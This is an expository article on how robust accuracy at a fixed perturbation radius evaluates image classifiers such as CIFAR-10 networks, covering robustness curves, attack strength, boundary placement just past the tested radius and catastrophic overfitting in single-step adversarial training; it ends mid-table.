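# Robust accuracy at a single perturbation radius: what it measures and how it can be gamed

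## Robust accuracy, perturbation radius and robustness curves

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to mislead it. For image classifiers, researchers usually report it as a single number, robust accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration up to a fixed size, called the perturbation radius (ε). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is most often 8/255, and the field's best-known leaderboard ranks models by their robust accuracy at that one value.

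The subject goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adding a hardly perceptible perturbation to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

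In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such tiny changes can be enough. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. The shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and an image has thousands of input values. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. They also changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with a perturbation no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

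The problem is still open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### The size of a perturbation

To a computer, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers: 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. A norm turns that list into one number for its size, and three norms are common in this literature:

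- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

Each colour value in an 8-bit image is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100, for example, could become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image at once, raising some and lowering others.

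The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels gives a perturbation of about 1.74 in ℓ2 and about 96 in ℓ1. The usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker move every value by only about 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127. The norm and radius together determine which perturbations are allowed. Researchers call that pair, or any other set of limits on the attacker, a threat model.

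### Boundary distance and the robustness curve

For an image x with true label y, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier predict a class other than y. This is the boundary distance, the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, where the prediction stops being correct. If the classifier already gets x wrong, d(x) is zero. Robust error at radius ε is P(d(x) ≤ ε), the probability that a randomly drawn image has a boundary distance of at most ε. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

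Nothing in the definition favours a particular ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robust error for every ε at once, and they set the resulting robustness curve against what they called "point-wise" measures, which fix one norm and one radius. The curve starts at the ordinary test error, where ε is zero, and can only rise. In statistical terms it is the cumulative distribution of the boundary distances. (Plotted as robust accuracy, it starts at ordinary accuracy and can only fall.)

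Robust accuracy at a single ε is a point-wise measure, giving the fraction of images whose boundary distance exceeds ε but not how far each distance is above or below it. Suppose five images have boundary distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 40 levels. Robust accuracy is then 60% at ε = 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255. Moving the fourth image from 9 levels to 200, or the third from 6 to just above zero, would leave the score at 8/255 unchanged. Each score is only one point on the robustness curve, and the curves of two models can cross, so the choice of ε can determine which model looks better.

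A robustness curve is still specific to one norm. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, switching between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ only stretches or compresses the curve. When the decision boundary is curved, switching norms can also change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, every data point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to one at that radius, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves for the same points and classifier rise in steps.

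Most papers have nonetheless reported robust accuracy at individual radii rather than as a curve. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) reviewed 22 publications on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one radius, five gave results for a handful, and five considered the range of radii at length.

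### Adversarial training

The perturbation radius ε is also used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data. They made these with the fast gradient sign method, which changes an input by one step of size ε in a direction that raises the network's loss, a measure of how bad its prediction is. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

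Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that later work took over. With θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack: given the current network, find the permitted perturbation that does the most damage. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the damaged images. If the worst permitted perturbation leaves the loss low, every other permitted perturbation does too, so a perfect solution would amount to a guarantee. The guarantee would stop at ε, because perturbations larger than ε do not appear in the formula.

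For large networks an exact solution of the inner problem is out of reach. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The search begins at a random point within the radius. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, keeps only its sign, and moves every value up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of two levels and an ε of eight. If the red value of 100 is again the original, the random start is 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection returns to 108. The value is still 108 after each remaining step.

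They had some evidence that this approximation is good. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Training this way somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. Their wider CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after normal training, and the adversarially trained network in their main results scored 87.3%.

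### Where the customary radii came from

Mądry and colleagues used radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which became customary. They presented the ℓ∞ ball as a rough stand-in for perceptual similarity but gave no argument for the two radii.

Both radii have precedents. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25 on MNIST, reasoning that the pixels are nearly binary, "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes inside a band of width 0.5, and that people read such images without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, where the data were scaled differently, they used 0.1 without explanation. A radius of eight levels appears a little later in work on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) both report results at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, with eight as just one value in the series.

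Risse and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had given reasons for the canonical thresholds. The argument from ink does give some reason for the MNIST threshold of 0.3, but it also suggests that robustness at this radius is less impressive than it sounds. A blank pixel can rise to 0.3 at most and a fully inked one can fall only to 0.7, so rounding every pixel at 0.5 undoes the attack on a purely black-and-white digit. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that binarising the pixels on MNIST yields similarly robust models without adversarial training. Beyond 0.5 the task becomes impossible, since the attacker can turn any digit into a uniformly grey square.

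Later papers mostly reused these radii. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the leaderboard that now ranks robust models, took its CIFAR-10 values of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 from the existing literature. Its stated rationale is that the true label should stay the same for every image within the radius. This supports an upper limit on the radius, though the size of that limit is open to question, and it does not explain why the test uses 8/255 rather than 6/255 or 10/255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still adopts 8/255 as "similar to all previous works", although it lowers the radius to 3/255 for one set of greyscale images to avoid distorting them too much.

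The evaluation checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes justifying any perturbation bound and plotting accuracy against perturbation size. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that the small-perturbation rules correspond to no specific security concern. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture as visibly as they like, because the audience is on their side. Carlini and colleagues accepted that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited but considered it useful, because a model that fails even there will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

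### Why attacks give only an upper bound

In practice d(x) is almost never known, although the discussion so far has assumed it is. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the radius, or the attack may have missed one. Let d′(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that some attack found. Since d′(x) can't be smaller than d(x), the share of images with d′(x) > ε is at least as large as the share with d(x) > ε. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified methods give a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving that no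 perturbation within a certified radius can change the prediction.

The gap can be substantial even in careful work. Mądry and colleagues tested their own trained networks with attacks of increasing strength:

| Test set and radius | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | none | 98.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | one gradient step | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
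| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | none | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | one gradient step | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Within each test set, every row used the same network and radius. Only the attacker's effort varied, and on CIFAR-10 it changed the score by more than ten percentage points. A high score may therefore mean a strong model or a weak attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the standard test, a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, offers no way to tell which.

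Sometimes an attack is weak because of how it was implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks and scored each by how closely its robustness curve approached the best curve all of them could produce together. One refined version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

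In other cases the cause is gradient masking, a property of the model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist, for instance because the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the specific defence. They also list some simple checks. A larger radius should never lower the attack's success rate, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, gradient masking is probably the reason.

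The type of attack also affects how much of the curve a tester gets from one run. PGD looks for any successful perturbation within a fixed ε, so the simplest way to trace the curve is to rerun it at each radius. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run per image estimates d(x), and sorting those estimates gives the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues build their evaluation on attacks of this kind. The estimates are still upper bounds, so a weak minimum-norm attack overestimates robustness along the entire curve.

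### Wrong at the radius, or right only there

A robustness score can mislead in two ways. It may be wrong at the stated radius because the attack missed adversarial examples, or it may be right at that radius but give little information about anything else. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, but a score at 8/255 doesn't show how much accuracy differs at 4/255 or 16/255. The MNIST network in the table above remains robust up to its training radius of 0.3, but its accuracy drops sharply just beyond that.

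A stronger attack at the same ε can expose a wrong measurement, but the tester has to change the threat model to find out what happens at a larger radius or under another norm.

Both failures become more likely once people train and select models for the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

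A measure can be gamed in this sense without anyone intending it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four kinds of Goodhart failure, only one of which involves someone trying to exploit the measure. An optimiser that minimises loss inside ε is not directed to reduce loss outside it. A researcher who tries twenty variants of a defence and keeps the one that scores best against a standard attack may well have picked the variant on which that attack works worst, rather than the most robust one. Carlini and colleagues warned honest researchers about this kind of unintentional self-deception.

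## Decision boundaries placed just beyond the tested radius

Robust accuracy at 8/255 counts a correctly classified image as a success whether the nearest decision boundary is 9/255 or 90/255 away. Risse and colleagues pointed out that a training procedure could therefore lower robust error by moving decision boundaries just beyond the tested radius around each image. In their view, this would not further the goals of robustness research, because a fixed ε is a simplification. Perturbations smaller than ε should almost certainly not change the label, but human perception does not change abruptly at that size. They wrote that a robustness curve cannot prevent the effect but lets a tester detect it.

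They illustrated the idea with toy data and two boundaries that both separate the classes perfectly. A smooth boundary runs close to half of the points and far from the rest. A winding one keeps every point more than ε but less than 2ε away. At radius ε, the winding boundary has a robust error of 0 and the smooth one 0.5. At 2ε, the winding boundary's error rises to 1, while the smooth one's stays at 0.5.

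### Ten images and two models

The same thing can happen at radii typical of CIFAR-10, for example with two models that both classify the same ten images correctly. In Model A, every image is 9/255 from the decision boundary. In Model B, seven images are 20/255 from the boundary and the other three are 6/255 from it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 5/255 | 100% | 100% |
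| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 100% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy at 10/255 | 0% | 70% |
| Mean boundary distance | 9/255 | 15.8/255 |

At the usual radius, Model A's robust accuracy is 30 percentage points higher than Model B's. If an attacker can change each colour value by two more levels, Model A can be fooled on every image, while Model B's robust accuracy stays the same.

The mean distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Model A's curve stays at 100% for 9 levels and then drops to zero, so its area is 9. Model B's stays at 100% for 6 levels and at 70% for another 14, so its area is 6 + 9.8 = 15.8. The mean therefore weights all radii equally, which is as much a choice as picking 8/255. Moving one of Model B's safest images from 20 levels to 100 would raise its mean by 8, but the three images at 6 would be no more robust.

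### Either order at chosen radii

The ranking of models A and B by robust accuracy reverses once as the radius grows. Risse and colleagues proved that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse any finite number of times. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive radii, T₁ and T₂, there exist a data distribution and two classifiers, c₁ and c₂, such that c₁ has lower robust error than c₂ at every radius in T₁ and higher robust error at every radius in T₂.

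The construction needs only a number line. Put a point of class 0 at −6.5 with probability 2/3, and a point of class 1 at 5.5 with probability 1/3. Classifier c₁ predicts class 1 from −5 upwards, and c₂ predicts class 1 from 5 upwards. Both are right about both points. The distances to the two boundaries are:

| | Distance to c₁'s boundary at −5 | Distance to c₂'s boundary at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 point at −6.5 (weight 2/3) | 1.5 | 11.5 |
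| Class 1 point at 5.5 (weight 1/3) | 10.5 | 0.5 |

At radius 1, an attacker cannot fool c₁ but can push the class 1 point across c₂'s boundary, so the robust error is 0 for c₁ and 1/3 for c₂. At radius 2, the attacker can also push the class 0 point across c₁'s boundary. This raises c₁'s robust error to 2/3 while c₂'s stays at 1/3, so c₂ now has the lower error.

Producing more reversals requires only more points. At radii that are small compared with the gap between the boundaries, points just left of −5 affect only c₁'s error and points just right of 5 affect only c₂'s. We can therefore choose the radii at which each classifier's error rises by placing points at those distances from its boundary.

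### Crossing curves on CIFAR-10

The theorem concerns data made for the purpose, and trained networks might in practice have curves that never cross. Risse and colleagues checked this on five CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had released, using ℓ∞ perturbations. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training. A third used a robust loss, which comes from work on provable defences. The remaining two used margin regularisation, a penalty that encourages large boundary distances ("margin" is this literature's usual word for boundary distance). One combined the penalty with adversarial training, and the other applied it to several norms at once. Restated as robust accuracy, the results were:

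| Radius | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial | Multi-norm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, the third best at 4/255 and the second worst at 8/255. All three radii fall within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use, so an author could have picked any of them without the choice seeming unusual.

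Changing the norm can also reverse a ranking. A network trained with margin regularisation for an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 beat the multi-norm network under ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, but lost to it under ℓ2 perturbations of 0.1, the threat model it was trained for. Even for linear classifiers, two curves can cross in one norm but not in another, because changing the norm stretches each curve by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights.

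Most of the papers in their survey reported a single radius, so readers cannot spot a crossing. Five covered a range of radii in detail, and three of those analysed randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image and produces a certified radius for each image as a matter of course.

The rankings are weak evidence about strong models, because each network had just two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a hidden layer of 100 units. Adversarial training reached 8% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from the training radius, since the plotted CIFAR-10 network that combined margin regularisation with adversarial training was trained at only 2/255. The attack was PGD with the default settings of a public software library, so all these accuracies are upper bounds,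 and a stronger attack could reorder methods that are a point or two apart.

### A change of slope at the training radius

If decision boundaries were clustered just past ε, the robustness curve would steepen suddenly there. The curve is the cumulative distribution of boundary distances, so its slope at a given radius is the density of images whose boundary lies at that distance. The slope is therefore better evidence of clustering than crossing curves, which don't show it.

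Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks with margin regularisation and adversarial training on four data sets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the training radius was 0.1, and both curves change slope at about that radius. They described no such change for German traffic signs or CIFAR-10, where the training radii were 4/255 and 2/255. They said only that the change in slope "could be a sign of overfitting" to the threat models used in training.

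That caution was justified because PGD may have missed adversarial examples within a radius of 0.1, which would flatten the measured curve up to that point and exaggerate the bend. The training also included a margin penalty, so the bend might not appear under plain adversarial training. It probably does on MNIST, where the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network drops sharply just beyond its training radius of 0.3.

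### How the training loss treats distance

Minimising robust error directly would not push a boundary from 9/255 out to 20/255. However, robust error jumps between success and failure and has no useful gradient, so adversarial training minimises cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one.

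If a boundary lies just beyond ε, the worst permitted version of the image has a gap barely above zero. The image already counts as a success under robust error, but its loss is about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, and a wider gap at ε often means a more distant boundary. The boundary-shifting argument is too simple in this respect, because the loss that researchers minimise keeps falling after robust error reaches zero.

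A wider gap does not have to mean a more distant boundary, though. Say the gap shrinks steadily along the path of the attack, so that at distance r from the image it is

g(r) = s · (D − r)

where D is the boundary distance and s is the steepness. With D = 9 levels and s = 1, the gap at 8 levels is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Doubling D to 18 raises the gap to 10 and cuts the loss to about 0.00005. Leaving D at 9 and raising s to 10 has exactly the same effect on the loss. The poster for *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* makes this objection to cross-entropy: rescaling can reduce the loss while the actual margin stays the same.

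Steepness increases the loss on images that fail within ε. For an image with a boundary distance of 6, the gap at 8 levels is −2s, which becomes more negative as s rises. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks fail on about half of the test images at 8/255, and if many training images are equally hard, steepness adds a lot to the training loss. MNIST is much easier to fit. That may be why the bend showed up on the greyscale sets and not on CIFAR-10, though nobody appears to have tested this.

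Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proved in *MMA Training* that the effect of adversarial training at a fixed ε on a single image's distance to the decision boundary depends on whether the boundary lies beyond, inside or exactly at ε. Their proof uses a loss based directly on the score gap. If the boundary lies beyond ε, an update that lowers the worst loss within ε raises a lower bound on the distance, though the distance may grow or shrink as long as it stays above ε. If the boundary lies inside ε, the same update raises only an upper bound, so the distance may not increase. If the boundary is exactly at ε, the update increases the distance.

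Their experiments fit this account. Training on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 from the start produced a network with about 10% accuracy at every radius, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they raised the radius gradually from zero over 50 epochs, fewer images had boundaries inside the current radius, and the final network scored 58.4% on clean images and 41.1% at 8/255.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the movement directly. They derived a formula for the speed at which the nearest boundary moves away from an image during training:

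speed = (rate at which the update raises the score gap at the nearest boundary point) ÷ (steepness of the gap at that point)

The steeper the scores are at the boundary, the less a given improvement moves it. In two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, a single step of adversarial training at 8/255 moved the boundary closer to 28.8% and 29.4% of the correctly classified images with boundary distances below 8/255, even though the update came from those same images.

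Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that successful attacks on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network changed its scores less than unsuccessful attacks did. They concluded that the failures come from the position of the decision boundary rather than from unstable scores. A simpler explanation is that an image with a small gap between class scores needs only a small change to be misclassified. Under either explanation, keeping the outputs steady within ε did not put these images far enough from the boundary.

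### How many boundaries lie just past the radius

Xu and colleagues also tested finished networks at several radii with AutoAttack, which makes it possible to look for a pile-up. Their ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a training radius of 8/255, scored 85.7% on clean images, 71.2% at 4/255, 53.2% at 8/255, 32.9% at 12/255 and 16.1% at 16/255. The differences between these scores give the share of images whose measured boundary distance falls in each band:

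| Measured boundary distance | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Already misclassified | 14.4% |
| 0 to 4/255 | 14.4% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 18.0% |
| 8/255 to 12/255 | 20.3% |
| 12/255 to 16/255 | 16.8% |
| Above 16/255 | 16.1% |

The band just past the training radius contains the most images, but only by about two percentage points. Even if every image in it were 8.1/255 from the decision boundary, they would make up only a fifth of the test set, compared with all ten images in Model A. Accuracy declines steadily as the perturbation radius passes the training radius.

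Ding and colleagues saw a similar spread during training. They tracked the estimated ℓ2 boundary distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images in a network trained at a radius of 2.5, five times the customary ℓ2 radius. Some distances rose above 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05 at the end. They write that training "gives up" on the hard images. Unlike boundary-shifting, this failure lowers the score at the training radius, because those images count as errors.

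Fashion-MNIST looks more like Model A. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a network trained at radius 0.1 whose accuracy under a strong PGD attack falls from 72.98% at 0.1 to 8.35% at 0.2. Nearly 65% of the test images therefore have a measured boundary distance between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 37% between the training radius and twice that radius for the CIFAR-10 network above. One of the networks in which Risse and colleagues saw a bend used the same data set and training radius, but this network was trained with plain adversarial training. Nothing was measured between 0.1 and 0.2, so the accuracy could drop abruptly at 0.11 or decline evenly. Some of the loss could also be unavoidable, since images from different classes begin to come within reach of each other at larger radii.

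Recent measurements of this kind are scarce. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, contrast their evaluation with the many papers that test at a single radius, typically 8/255. They add tests at 1, 2 and 4/255 but none above 8/255, their training radius. Tests below the training radius can reveal other problems, but they cannot detect a decision boundary at 9/255.

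### Training on the distance itself

If a fixed ε is the problem, training could work on boundary distance directly. Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ J(x)

where the first sum runs over correctly classified images, the second over misclassified ones, and J is an ordinary classification loss. For each correctly classified image, an attack estimates the smallest successful perturbation. It runs PGD at an initial size and then searches along the line it has found for the point where the prediction changes. The network trains on that point, so every image has its own ε, which changes as the network improves.

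They compared networks under 320 PGD attacks, some aimed at the network being tested and others carried over from different networks. Three of the results on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations, were:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% |

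At 8/255 the three networks are within about one point of each other in robust accuracy, so a leaderboard at that radius would show them as nearly equal. At 16/255 one of the PGD networks is almost twice as accurate as the other, but its clean accuracy is 16 points lower. MMA training achieves much of the improvement at larger radii while losing less than one point of clean accuracy.

Xu and colleagues did not find that advantage in their later comparison. Under AutoAttack, their MMA network scored 44.0% at 8/255 and 13.8% at 16/255, below plain adversarial training at both radii. The two comparisons differ in attacks and training details, and either difference could explain the reversal.

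Xu and colleagues' method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), uses a loss that falls exponentially with distance from the decision boundary, so training prioritises images close to a boundary. In the first training step on a naturally trained network, it reduced the share of images within 4/255 of a boundary whose boundary moved closer from 29.2% to 15.3%. The fully trained CIFAR-10 network scored 54.7% at 8/255 and 20.8% at 16/255, against 53.2% and 16.1% for adversarial training. However, TRADES, an older method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, scored 21.6% at 16/255 without working on boundary distances directly, though its clean accuracy was lower. Xu and colleagues chose every method's settings for robust accuracy at 8/255, so the scores at 16/255 also come from models selected at the smaller radius.

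These methods also have thresholds. MMA training stops increasing an image's distance once it reaches d_max, and DyART's loss drops to zero at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) compares DyART with a simpler margin loss and describes the same cut-off in both, with zero loss beyond a minimum margin chosen by the user. A boundary just past that margin therefore gives zero loss, whereas cross-entropy would still be positive. These methods avoid the problem in practice because their designers set the cut-off well beyond the radius used for testing.

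### The opposite complaint: too much margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training causes an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions". They argue that this places decision boundaries too far from the data, which reduces clean accuracy.

Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training set. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula for such a helper image:

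x_helper = x + 2 · (x_PGD − x)

PGD finds an adversarial image, and the helper lies twice as far from the original in the same direction. If the attack moves a red value from 100 to 108, the helper's value is 116. Training then teaches the model to predict the correct class at 108 and a wrong class at 116, which moves the decision boundary between them.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy without compromising robustness. But their method, HAT, trims the margin just outside the training radius, and a test at 8/255 cannot detect robustness lost between 8/255 and 16/255. Of these methods, HAT comes closest to deliberately placing boundaries just past the threshold, though its stated aim is better accuracy on clean images.

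The finding counts against the idea that adversarial training routinely leaves decision boundaries just outside ε. But it concerns distance along particular directions, and an image that is far from the boundary in one direction can still be close to it in another.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, built on the same finding and attributed it to using one ε for every image. They ranked correctly classified training images by estimated boundary distance and gave each group its own training radius. For the 30% with the largest distances, the radius was the smallest distance among them. Misclassified images received a radius of zero. This scheme is meant to keep boundary distances moderate, while MMA training is meant to increase them up to a high limit.

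### If the attacker cannot exceed ε

The disagreement is about whether robustness beyond ε has any value. If attackers cannot go past 8/255, Model A is the better model. It withstands every permitted attack, while Model B fails on three images in ten, and its extra distance on the other seven protects only against attacks that cannot occur. Trimming excess margin to gain clean accuracy is then also sensible.

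The assumption would hold if, for example, part of a system physically prevented larger changes. It is hard to defend for the benchmark radii, which researchers inherited without a security argument for stopping at eight levels. Liang, Liang and colleagues make this criticism in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* and recommend measuring each image's distance from the decision boundary instead. They also suggest that the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may just mean that networks are most robust at different radii, since an ordinary network is best at ε = 0 and an adversarially trained one at the customary ε. Ding and colleagues recommend MMA training when the attack size is unknown, which they say is common in practice.

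Model A can still be the better choice when the attacker's limit is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 8/255 with probability p and 10/255 otherwise. Model A's expected robust accuracy is p, while Model B's is 70% at either limit, so Model A is better when p is above 0.7.

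## Single-step training that is robust at the full radius but not inside it

A decision boundary at 9/255 doesn't affect robust accuracy at 8/255, but one at 2/255 should lower it if the attack finds the boundary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest attack used in adversarial training, can miss it. Some networks trained on FGSM examples withstand almost every FGSM attack at 8/255 but have a true robust accuracy of about zero.

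### One step to the edge

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every colour value by the full radius:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The permitted ℓ∞ perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and FGSM picks one of its corners. At ε = 8/255, for example, FGSM changes a red value of 100 to either 108 or 92.

If the loss were a linear function of the image, that corner would be the worst point in the cube, and a smaller step toward it would always raise the loss less. Real losses are curved, so the worst point can lie closer to the image. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the corner but does not train on the points between the corner and the image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) points out that the loss may then fall only near the edge of the cube and rise inside it.

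FGSM is attractive because it needs only one gradient computation to attack a batch of images, while PGD with seven steps needs seven. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) in 3.2 hours with a single step and 11.1 hours with seven. Researchers had mostly dismissed single-step training because PGD defeated the resulting networks. In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter revived it by adding a random starting point, which made it about as effective as PGD training. They also described a sudden failure during training, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

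### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 13, its accuracy against FGSM jumped, while its accuracy against ten-step PGD fell to zero. They went back to the network as it stood at epoch 12, resumed training and tested it batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

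- **Batches 0 to 140:** The network withstands PGD on many test images. Long FGSM steps fool it more often than short ones.
- **Batches 140 to 392:** PGD accuracy drops to zero, and the nearest decision boundary moves closer to the images. Accuracy against FGSM steps of different lengths rises to nearly the same level, so the FGSM direction no longer leads to many errors.
- **Batches 392 to 784:** PGD accuracy stays at zero. The gradients grow quickly, and short FGSM steps begin to fool the network more often than long ones.

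The network lost all of its robustness against PGD in about 1.3 epochs. Its accuracy against FGSM rose on test images as well as training images, so it had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

Networks rarely recover from this state without help, probably because the FGSM examples they train on have become easy and no longer expose the problem. But in one of Kim and colleagues' networks, PGD accuracy collapsed at epoch 22, returned between epochs 45 and 72, and then disappeared permanently.

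Clean accuracy gives no warning. Kim and colleagues compared single-step training with a random start, after its collapse, with seven-step PGD training:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
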